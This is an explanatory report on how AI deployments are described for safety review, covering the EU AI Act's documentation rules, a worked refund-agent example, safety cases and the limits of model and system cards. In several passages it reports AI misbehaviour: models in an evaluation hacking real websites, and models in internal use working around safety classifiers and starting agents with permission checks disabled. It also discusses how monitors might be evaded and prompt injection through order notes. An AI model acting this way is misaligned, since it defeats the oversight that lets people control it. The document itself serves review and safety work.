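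The second point covers how the provider built the system, including any pre-trained models from other companies, the training data and the assumptions about the people deployers will use it on. The provider must also describe the architecture, human oversight, cybersecurity and any planned changes, and include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

The third covers limits and control. The provider must state the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups, and name foreseeable unintended outcomes.

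The other six points are shorter and cover performance metrics, risk management, changes over the system's life, technical standards, the EU declaration of conformity and monitoring after release.

Under the current rule on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, providers must draw up this documentation before they put a high-risk system on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. Smaller companies may present the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

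These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of Annex IV but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. To tell whether a system is exempt, an authority will need to know exactly which version was on sale and what the provider has changed since.

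Providers have little official guidance so far on how much to write under each heading. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has produced a guide of more than 50 pages, *Technical documentation guideline*, as part of its regulatory sandbox.

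### What the three templates leave out

Of the three, MHRA's elements best describe who uses a product and on whom. Khlaaf's categories are better for tracing how a harm could arise, and Annex IV is by far the most thorough on how the provider built and tested the system. All three give little detail on permissions. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how the system interacts with outside software, but has no entry for how much money the system may spend through that software. It also requires the instructions written for the deployer, which are different from the deployer's instructions to the model.

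None of the three has a field for scale or duration, probably because they were made with products in mind. A manufacturer may sell a product for years and be unable to predict how many customers it will have. A company that deploys an agent in its own business can usually forecast the number of conversations and set an end date, so its reviewer should ask for both.

### A worked example: the refund agent

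Suppose an online shop asks its reviewer, "Can we deploy an AI agent for customer service?" (The shop and its figures are invented.) The reviewer cannot tell how much money is at risk, because the agent might only answer questions or might be able to pay out any sum. The shop then explains that the agent will handle 20,000 conversations a month and may refund up to $50, once per conversation. The most it could lose in refunds is:

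20,000 × $50 = $1,000,000 a month

A loss that large would require a wrongful $50 refund in every conversation, which is very unlikely. But the shop can bring the maximum down cheaply. If the payment software stops the agent's refunds once they reach $5,000 in a day, the most the shop can lose over 30 days is:

30 × $5,000 = $150,000

The cap lowers the maximum by 85%, from $1 million to $150,000, and makes it independent of the forecast. If a sale doubled the number of conversations to 40,000, the maximum would rise to $2 million without the cap but stay at $150,000 with it.

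The cap also means that fraudulent refunds can delay valid ones. The agent has about 667 conversations on an average day. If a tenth of them end in a legitimate refund averaging $30, the shop pays out about $2,000, which leaves $3,000 under the cap. Sixty fraudulent refunds of $50 would use that up, and customers with valid claims would have to wait for the next day or for a member of staff.

The reviewer also has to ask how the software counts. If the cap resets at midnight, a fraudster could take $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after. If the day's total is $4,950 and 20 conversations check it at the same moment, each check shows room for one more $50 refund, so all 20 go through and the total reaches $5,950. Programmers call this a race condition. Khlaaf cites race conditions as an example of a failure caused by a system's design rather than by chance, so a long run of quiet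 days without an error would be weak evidence that the cap works.

A limit of one refund per conversation would still let one customer take $5,000 by opening 100 conversations, so the shop also limits refunds to one per order. The next table gives the full description, with the main hazards that each detail reveals or rules out.

| Detail | Hazards it reveals | Hazards it rules out or limits |
|---|---|---|
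| Purpose: answer questions about orders; refund missing or faulty goods | Wrong refunds; wrong answers about the refund rules | Few, until something enforces the purpose |
| Users: customers logged in to an account | Fraud with stolen accounts; worse decisions for people who write poor English | Anonymous abuse |
| Access route: chat window on the shop's website | Scripts that open hundreds of conversations | Direct requests from other companies' software |
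| Version: one fixed model and set of instructions | The supplier withdraws the model during the trial | Untested changes after an update |
| Tools: look up the customer's own orders; refund up to $50 to the original card | Repeated claims for one order | Large single refunds; payments to a stranger's card |
| Data: name, address and order history | A thief with a stolen account learns a home address; text in an order note misleads the agent | Leaks of card numbers or other customers' records |
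| Human decisions: staff decide claims above $50 | Claims pile up overnight; tired staff approve everything | Agent errors on expensive goods |
| Safeguards: payment software enforces the $5,000 daily cap and one refund per order | Honest customers wait once refunds hit the cap | Refund losses above $150,000 in 30 days; repeated claims |
| Scale: 20,000 conversations a month | A 1% error rate means 200 bad conversations a month | None, unless the shop limits the number |
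| Duration: 30 days in spring | The trial misses the rush of returns after Christmas | Losses that continue unnoticed for months |
| Excluded use: advice on whether a damaged product is safe | Customers ask anyway | Dangerous advice, if a filter sends these questions to staff |

The $150,000 covers only refunds. If the agent misstates the shop's policy, the shop may have to honour the agent's version, and the refund cap would not limit that cost. Lei and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares.

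### Drawing and reading a diagram

The description so far lists the parts of the system but not their connections, which an architecture diagram shows. Engineers also call it a data-flow diagram if its arrows are labelled with the data that moves along them. Annex IV requires a description of how software components feed into each other. A provider could write this as text, but a missing connection is usually easier to spot in a drawing.

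To draw a data flow diagram, the developer starts with the people and organisations outside the system, then adds every component that handles data. The developer draws an arrow for each movement of data and labels it with what moves. Finally, the developer marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parties that have no control over each other. Formal diagrams show these boundaries as dashed lines, but this simplified drawing of the refund agent uses double bars.

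```
Customer <--messages, replies--||--> Agent <--order records--> Order database

|

| refund request

v
                                Refund service --payment--||--> Payment company

|

| refund record

v
                                      Log --daily report--> Supervisor
```

A reviewer can start from a harm and trace the diagram backwards. Money leaves through the arrow to the payment company, and the only component before that arrow is the refund service, so a cap there applies to every refund the agent requests. If the cap were only in the agent's instructions, a customer who persuaded the agent to ignore them would face no further check. The supervisor can't stop a payment, because the daily report arrives after the money has gone.

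The reviewer can also trace forwards from anything an outsider controls. The customer's messages go straight to the agent, but an outsider's text can also reach it through the shop's own order database, which may contain delivery notes that customers typed in. The developer might have filtered the chat messages and forgotten the notes.

The diagram is only useful if it matches the real system. The shop's engineers can check it against the list of the agent's accounts and passwords. If the agent has a password for the email server and the diagram has no email server, either the diagram or the agent's access needs correcting. Even an accurate diagram leaves out some risks, such as customers gradually learning which stories get refunds.

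### How much detail is enough?

The MHRA leaves the level of detail to the maker but advises that, if in doubt, being more specific is generally simpler and safer. In McDermid and colleagues' template for the safety argument, the developer has to argue that the description specifies each relevant element "to an appropriate level of detail" and support this with a validation report. Neither source gives a general rule for how much detail is appropriate.

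Two questions make a workable test. Could somebody check the claim? And would a change in this detail alter the decision?

"Staff supervise the agent" is too vague to assess, because almost any arrangement would satisfy it. A reviewer can assess "A supervisor reads 50 randomly chosen conversations every working day and can switch off refunds" by looking at the records and trying the switch. If a claim matters to the decision but nobody can check it, the developer has to find evidence for it or restrict the system so that safety no longer depends on it.

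The second question keeps the description short. The colour of the chat window is easy to check, but no reviewer would change their mind over it. The daily cap belongs in the description because raising it to $10,000 would double the maximum loss to $300,000. The model version belongs there too, even if nobody knows in advance what a new version would do, because the old test results might not apply to it.

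Whether one detail matters can depend on other details. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $60 adds nothing to the maximum loss while the daily cap is in place, but would add $200,000 a month without it. The shop should still keep the $50 limit in the description, because it would matter again if someone raised or removed the cap.

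## How does a safety case turn a description into an argument?

The refund agent's description lists its $5,000 daily cap, 30-day trial, and 20,000 conversations a month, but doesn't explain why these facts make the agent safe enough. In a safety case, the developer has to supply that explanation. Buhl and colleagues consider this the defining feature of a safety case, which distinguishes it from a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

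### A small tree of claims

Safety engineers often set out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that together imply it underneath, and the evidence below those. The shop could draw this one for its refund agent:

```
The agent cannot give away more than $150,000 during the trial
|
+-- Every payout goes through the refund service
|      Evidence: list of the agent's accounts and passwords
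|
+-- The refund service pays out at most $5,000 a day
|      Evidence: test with many requests at the same moment
|
+-- The trial ends after 30 days
       Evidence: the agent's access expires automatically
```

The claims about the payout route and the length of the trial come directly from the deployment description. The top claim depends on all three supporting claims, because 30 days at $5,000 a day limits the total to $150,000 only if money can't be paid out by another route.

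Suppose the marketing team then lets the agent give unhappy customers a $20 voucher, which a different program issues. At one voucher per conversation, the agent could give away another $400,000 a month, and the cap would not stop it. The top claim would then be false, but the refund service would still pass its test and the trial would still end on time, so a reviewer who repeated only the test would find nothing wrong.

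The shop could fix this by counting vouchers towards the cap. It could also reword the top claim to cover only refunds, which would make the argument valid again without saving the shop any money.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real gap of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on contractors' chats. Any argument that assumed the filters covered all use was wrong about those chats, however well the filters had performed in tests.

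*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers can also put a probability on each claim and combine the probabilities. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the shop's three claims, and the claims are independent, the reviewer can be about 86% sure of the top-level claim. If doubts about the payout route lower confidence in that claim to 50%, confidence in the top-level claim drops to about 45%. The claims may not be independent, since a team that forgot a payout route may also have tested the cap carelessly. The general formula for two claims, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), allows for this, but somebody has to estimate P(A | B).

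### The six steps of Clymer and colleagues

Clymer and colleagues designed their method to assess the risk of catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the "deployment window", the period in which the system operates, is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

The developer starts by defining the system and the decision. The system includes all the AI models, the other software and the people who keep it safe, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. The decision might be to give 1,000 beta users access through a chat console. The other five steps use this information.

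| Step | What the developer does | What it takes from the description |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Specify unacceptable outcomes | Replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers | Where the weights are and who can reach them |
| 3. Justify assumptions about the setting | Shows, for example, that outsiders cannot steal the weights without the AI's help | Who has access, and on what terms |
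| 4. Divide the system into subsystems | Separates it into small groups, such as one agent and the model that monitors it | The components and their connections |
| 5. Assess each subsystem alone | Estimates the chance that any one group causes an unacceptable outcome | The number of copies, the monitoring and the deployment window |
| 6. Assess interactions | Looks for outcomes that several groups could cause together | Which groups can communicate, and who depends on them |

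Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. If the developer offered the model for download instead of through a chat console, the claim that the weights stay on the company's servers would be false from the first day, and the developer would have to rebuild most of the safety case's argument tree.

The fifth step shows how much a single detail can matter. In the simplest calculation, each of n subsystems has the same independent probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome, and the total risk is:

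1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, 1,000 copies give a risk of about 0.1%, but a million copies give a risk of 63%. A reviewer who does not know the number of copies cannot tell these deployments apart.

Clymer and colleagues reject this formula as too simple, partly because developers would react to a failed attempt. They consider an extreme policy in which the developer shuts down all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them seriously trying to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent and the systems keep trying, the probability is:

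P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

As an invented example, suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of getting caught, and the rest fail unnoticed. The risk that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is 1/50, or 2%. If the monitor covers only a tenth of the traffic stated in the description, the chance of catching an attempt falls to 4.9% and the risk rises to about 17%, even though the model hasn't changed.

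Even that may be too low, because a system that fails without getting caught might learn something about the monitoring and do better next time. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

The sixth step is harder because nobody can easily test a thousand agents acting together. Many agents might misbehave at once and leave the developer no time to respond. Hospitals or power grids might also come to rely on the agents, so that switching them off would do serious damage. The developer might then be unable to carry out the shutdown assumed in the step 5 calculation. Clymer and colleagues propose monitoring the communication between agents and measuring how much more they can do as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

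### Scope and the one-year buffer

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case by its components instead of the steps for writing it. They illustrate the four components with a sketch of a case for a widely available frontier model:

- The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year.
- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries.
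- The evidence includes expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, test results, and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release.
- The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

The first of the scope's three parts specifies the system and its intended deployment. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff.

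The developer also has to list which changes to the system or its deployment the case already covers and which would require updating it. For instance, letting more people use the model or training it further might require a new argument.

Finally, the scope includes any other limits on the case. For example, a case might be valid for two years, assume that users cannot get around a particular safeguard, and exclude use for medical diagnosis.

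The sketch uses a buffer to account for later changes. People often get more out of a model after its release by writing better prompts or connecting it to new tools. The developer must therefore show that the model would still be safe after a year's worth of expected improvement from these sources. Once the improvement exceeds the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test and now scores 40. The developer allows a buffer of 12 points for the better prompts and tools it expects over the next year. That would bring the score to 52, so the model passes. If the score rises twice as fast as expected, the model uses up the buffer in six months and becomes dangerous after ten. A developer who waits until the end of the year to test again will discover this two months late, so the buffer is safe only if somebody keeps measuring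 the model.

The sketch also allows for additional training, using "over 10%" of the computing power of the original training run. This sets no upper limit, so a reviewer could not tell when the developer had used up the allowance. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch is only an illustration and might not be sufficient for a real system.

### Which arguments depend on the setting?

What Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument claims that the model is too weak to do harm in any realistic setting, so a voucher program or a gap in monitoring would not affect the argument. To support it, testers choose tasks the model would have to be able to do before it could cause the harm, train it on those tasks, and check that it still fails.

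Inability arguments still depend on one part of the description, the deployment window, because the developer has to show that the model will remain too weak during that time as people modify it. Testers are unlikely to find the best possible software to build around a model, so the developer also has to argue that outsiders will not do much better than the testers did.

The other three types of argument depend more on the setting:

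- A control argument accepts that the model might be dangerous if unrestricted, but claims that measures such as isolation or monitoring prevent the harm. It fails if those measures are missing in part of the deployment.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the system will behave well even though it could do harm. The tests behind it have to resemble real use, and they may not if millions of users try harder than the testers did to get around the safeguards.
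- A deference argument relies on AI advisers that judge other AI systems to be safe. The advisers would presumably need an accurate description too.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference as AI systems become more powerful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates a similar change. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument can rely heavily on the models' limited capabilities. Later, it will probably have to include monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access inside the company, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. To check the monitoring and restrictions, a reviewer needs a description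 of how the company uses its models.

### Does the argument start too late?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment and neglect how developers design the system and what happens to it later. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests, such as checking the effect of a bird strike, are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. According to the paper, no other safety-critical industry would accept a case based on testing the finished system without considering the earlier decisions.

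The paper's own claim tree has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment. For each hazard, a reviewer could check what the developer did during training, which safeguards apply at release, and how the developer watches for problems afterwards.

The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well. They say they focus on deployment decisions, though they also ask developers to describe how they trained the models and want auditors to keep checking the case after release. It fits Buhl and colleagues less well, because they recommend sketching the argument during development, using it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and updating it throughout the system's life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief.

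*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, contrasts language models with aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification, whereas developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its capabilities afterwards. A reviewer can therefore learn less from design records about how a model will behave, and has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

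But a reviewer may need to know about the training to judge what those tests are worth. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) describes the problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In one, the company had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model is safe. A description that began on release day would leave this out. The York view that a safety case has to go back to development is therefore right, although design records probably provide less evidence of safety for a language model than for an engine.

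### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises frontier safety cases for assessing a model's capabilities "in isolation of a specific deployment environment". This is compatible with the complaint, made in another paper Habli co-wrote, that such cases cover only deployment. A developer can write an entire safety case about the decision to release a model without considering any particular hospital or office that will use it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does this, since it covers anyone with a free account.

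BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects technical evidence with social and ethical questions, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including attention to context.

Habli and colleagues divide a safety case into four linked arguments. One justifies the ethical trade-offs to the people affected, and another covers hazards and controls in the wider system. The other two cover the model itself, one for models built for a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models.

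One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that the system recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training. A reviewer can then trace the argument from the clinical hazard to a decision about the model's design, which partly answers the objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

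This works because somebody knows what happens on the ward. For a general-purpose model, the people who deploy it would have to supply that part of the argument. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries have adopted safety cases because the method seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

### What developers have published

Developers' published arguments describe their own use of AI in more detail than their customers' use. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". No decision under Anthropic's safety policy depended on the report at the time.

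Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's models as a whole rather than a single release. It states that the likelihood of sabotage depends on both what the models can do and how people use them. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if the models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output. It says serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

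The report says that Anthropic's staff use Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. Anthropic knows less about how outsiders use it, but expects users to include major governments and other AI developers. Of the eight ways the report says sabotage could happen, one is inside other AI developers and another is inside major governments. Anthropic therefore has to assess these two risks with a weaker description of deployment than it has for its own offices.

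Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has one section on deployment and usage patterns and another on monitoring the training process. The section on training addresses part of the York criticism because it brings evidence from development into the argument.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a different argument, about whether AI could dangerously speed up research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This argument depends less on the deployment setting than the sabotage argument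 does, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

In its next full report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A description of the test environment as closed would have been wrong. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases, which Anthropic found only when it reviewed old records.

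The August report's argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they cannot do much harm without showing it. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The same report disclosed a model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Outsiders might not have learned of it otherwise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the reports must cover every publicly deployed model, but an internal one only if Anthropic decides it could pose significant extra risk.

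Other companies have published less of this kind of analysis. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares what several developers say about a model picking up bad goals while in use, and finds that only Anthropic's report on Mythos explicitly discusses this for a particular deployment. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 contain no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives more of the relevant evidence, including on monitoring, and Meta's report on Muse Spark combines its evidence into an overall assessment.

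## How much do model cards and system cards say about deployment?

Few AI developers publish a full safety case, so an outside reviewer often has to start from a model card or a system card. Model cards on public repositories usually leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know about deployment. The leading developers' system cards contain far more, but they mainly cover their own tests and products, so a company that builds on one of their models still has to describe what it has built.

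### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes it as a document with set sections, such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The format spread through Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The site adopted model cards after their inventors moved there, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face's template has a section on bias, risks and limitations, but developers don't have to fill it in.

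A model card can help a company decide whether to try a model. It may list the training data, test scores, licence and intended uses, but it can't cover what the company adds. The online shop with the refund agent could copy the model version from a card, but the card's author could not have known that the shop would connect the model to a payment system. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before anyone can drive it.

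Even the test scores may not carry over to a new setting. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 sentiment-analysis models, which sort text into positive, negative and neutral. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The scores that developers reported in their cards averaged 0.74, but the models averaged 0.41 on 1,000 new Reddit comments. Part of the drop may come from the comments, since the four people who labelled them agreed only moderately with each other.

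Kadasi and colleagues also conclude that about 88% of the developers who reported a score had overstated it. That seems too harsh, because the researchers often had to compare scores from different datasets, and an honest score on one dataset may not hold on another.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat trace system cards to Meta, which argued that documenting the model alone was not enough because risk arises where data, model and product meet. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, among other things. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long technical reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Microsoft's Transparency Notes for its Copilot products may be closer to a deployment description than either kind of system card, since they cover the data a product uses, its safety limits, its failure modes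 and the controls on its deployment.

### What the audits found

Liang and colleagues audited 32,111 model cards in 2024 and, according to Chae and colleagues' summary, found notable gaps in what developers wrote about limitations and evaluation. Later audits covered fewer cards but examined use more closely.

Kadasi and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded of 1,207 sentiment-analysis models on Hugging Face in August 2024. Four people each checked 39 template fields in every card and marked them as having full, partial or no information. By majority vote, 85% of the cards had no information on direct use, 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had none on out-of-scope uses.

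These percentages count every card equally, although people download very few of the models. The top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads among the 1,207. If 85% of the 500 cards lack details of direct use, the other 75 have them, and all 75 could belong to the top 100. In that case, three-quarters of the most downloaded models would have this information. The figure for out-of-scope uses depends less on this weighting. Only about five cards mention any, so even if all five belonged to the top 100, about 95% of those models' cards would still mention none.

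By contrast, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found in *AI Transparency Atlas* that roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards, for models of various types and sizes, mentioned out-of-scope uses. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, because a random sample of 100 cards would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The choice of models is probably the main reason. A sentiment classifier has one obvious job, so its developer may see no need to list uses it isn't meant for, while the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has more reason to list them. Mamirov and colleagues barely describe how they chose their cards, so they may also have picked unusually well-documented models.

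They also counted a category as present if a card mentioned it only superficially. They grouped headings by meaning, including 97 different headings for information about use. This generous counting probably explains less of the gap than it seems to, since annotators in the sentiment study could also mark information as partial if they found it in another part of the card. Developers' habits may have improved in the year or more between the two studies. The 60% figure is only approximate, and the paper confusingly lists it among categories that fell below 50%.

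Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models of any kind on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, in which a developer lists prohibited or restricted uses.

That count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy, but neither the Qwen cards nor the licences mention it. Including these models would raise the share with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%, but the lower figure is the right one for someone who has only the card.

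| Audit | Sample | Finding on limits of use |
|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment-analysis models, August 2024 | Out-of-scope uses absent from 99% of cards |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards for varied models, published 2025 | Out-of-scope uses present in roughly 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | Use policy mentioned in 21.2% |

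The audits' findings also seem to conflict on whether popular models have better cards. Kadasi and colleagues found a fairly strong link between downloads and complete documentation (a rank correlation of about 0.6). Chae and colleagues found almost no link between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords in a card. Both findings could be right, because every model in the 2026 sample is popular, while the sentiment models range from widely used to almost unused. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can contain as many of them as a useful test result.

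Well-regarded cards also have gaps. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from AI ethics guidelines. Five came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the training or evaluation data and results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none described security measures against outside threats.

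### One model, several deployments

A document that described only the model would be identical for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. As with the earlier versions, the two differ in their safeguards and in who can use them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model crashes that an earlier model had found in the web browser Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working attacks. With the safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the model would probably do worse against a real user's browser.

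Anthropic reported no such score for Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers consistently flagged requests during the cybersecurity tests, and on most interfaces flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on these tasks. A reviewer might refuse Fable after seeing only the Firefox result, even though its safeguards mostly block that ability, or approve Mythos after testing only Fable, without realising what Mythos could do.

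A third product, Claude Security, also uses Mythos to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review. All of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use it. They benefit from Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model, so a reviewer has to look at what the product lets them do.

The safeguards can also affect ordinary work. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Earlier, in July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. Within a day, an outside benchmarking firm found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

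A company that builds on Fable therefore can't fully describe its system by naming one model version, because some answers come from another model, which may have different weaknesses. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5.1 worked on the fallback model. A tester who excluded those cases because Fable hadn't produced the answers would have excluded all the failures.

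The product around a model can also make the model look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the 5.2 card about an exercise in which teams used Mythos on difficult biology tasks. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. A team with better tools might get better results from the same model.

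### Two current cards, field by field

The introduction to the card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 explains in one paragraph who can use each version. The card is more than 200 pages long, and the rest is mostly about tests. A reviewer can learn from that paragraph who can reach the model through Anthropic, but it cannot cover people who reach a model through another company's product, such as the refund agent's customers.

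The card's coverage of tools is similarly limited. Anthropic tested the model on agentic coding, computer use and web browsing. The tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read. A company that connects the model to its payroll software still has to test that connection itself.

Anthropic chose which of the two versions to test based on what it wanted to learn, and it states in each section which one it used. For cybersecurity, it tested Mythos with the safeguards off to measure the underlying ability. For harmful requests, it also tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat site, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's answers. A company that uses the API with its own instructions can't assume the same improvement.

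Anthropic is less clear about which safeguards Mythos 5.1 has. In the summary it says Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" in high-risk areas, but ten pages later it writes that Mythos "has no safeguards", which may refer only to the version that was tested. Someone reviewing a customer's Mythos deployment would need to ask which safeguards it has, because the answer determines what else the customer has to build.

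Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, raises a similar problem. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. This result is useful for judging the model without those safeguards, but a reviewer of the finished product also needs to know how many malicious requests get past them.

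The card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 also covers use inside Anthropic. Monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, there could be almost 1,000 cases in 10 million completions.

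Most of the detail on internal use is in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which has an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of the models. Anthropic argues in the report that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. A reviewer who reads only the system card therefore misses most of the detail on the deployment Anthropic considers riskier.

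The card refers readers to Anthropic's general Usage Policy for excluded uses. It gives much more detail on the uses that Anthropic tries to block. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search more often helps attackers. Anthropic also measured how many harmful cybersecurity requests its classifiers caught. A reviewer can check an exclusion like this more easily than one stated only in a policy.

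Reviewers should also check the dates of these documents. METR (2026), the outside evaluator, wrote a summary for the 5.2 card about the model's ability to do AI research. METR based it on API access and some information from Anthropic, and its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR directs readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

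Developers also correct their cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists changes dated two days after it was published. Anthropic revised its description of one safeguard and corrected several charts that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". When two versions share a model but have different safeguards, a wrong label can mislead a reviewer about which deployment the results apply to.

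Other developers' cards differ mainly in which tests they emphasise. Mamirov and colleagues compared five developers' documentation for models released in 2025 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations. Google's Gemini 3 card covered training data, architecture and safety evaluations, while xAI's Grok 4.1 card focused on refusals and resistance to attack. Meta's Llama 4 documentation gave more space to environmental impact and to how the model behaves after further training.

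### Proposals for fuller cards

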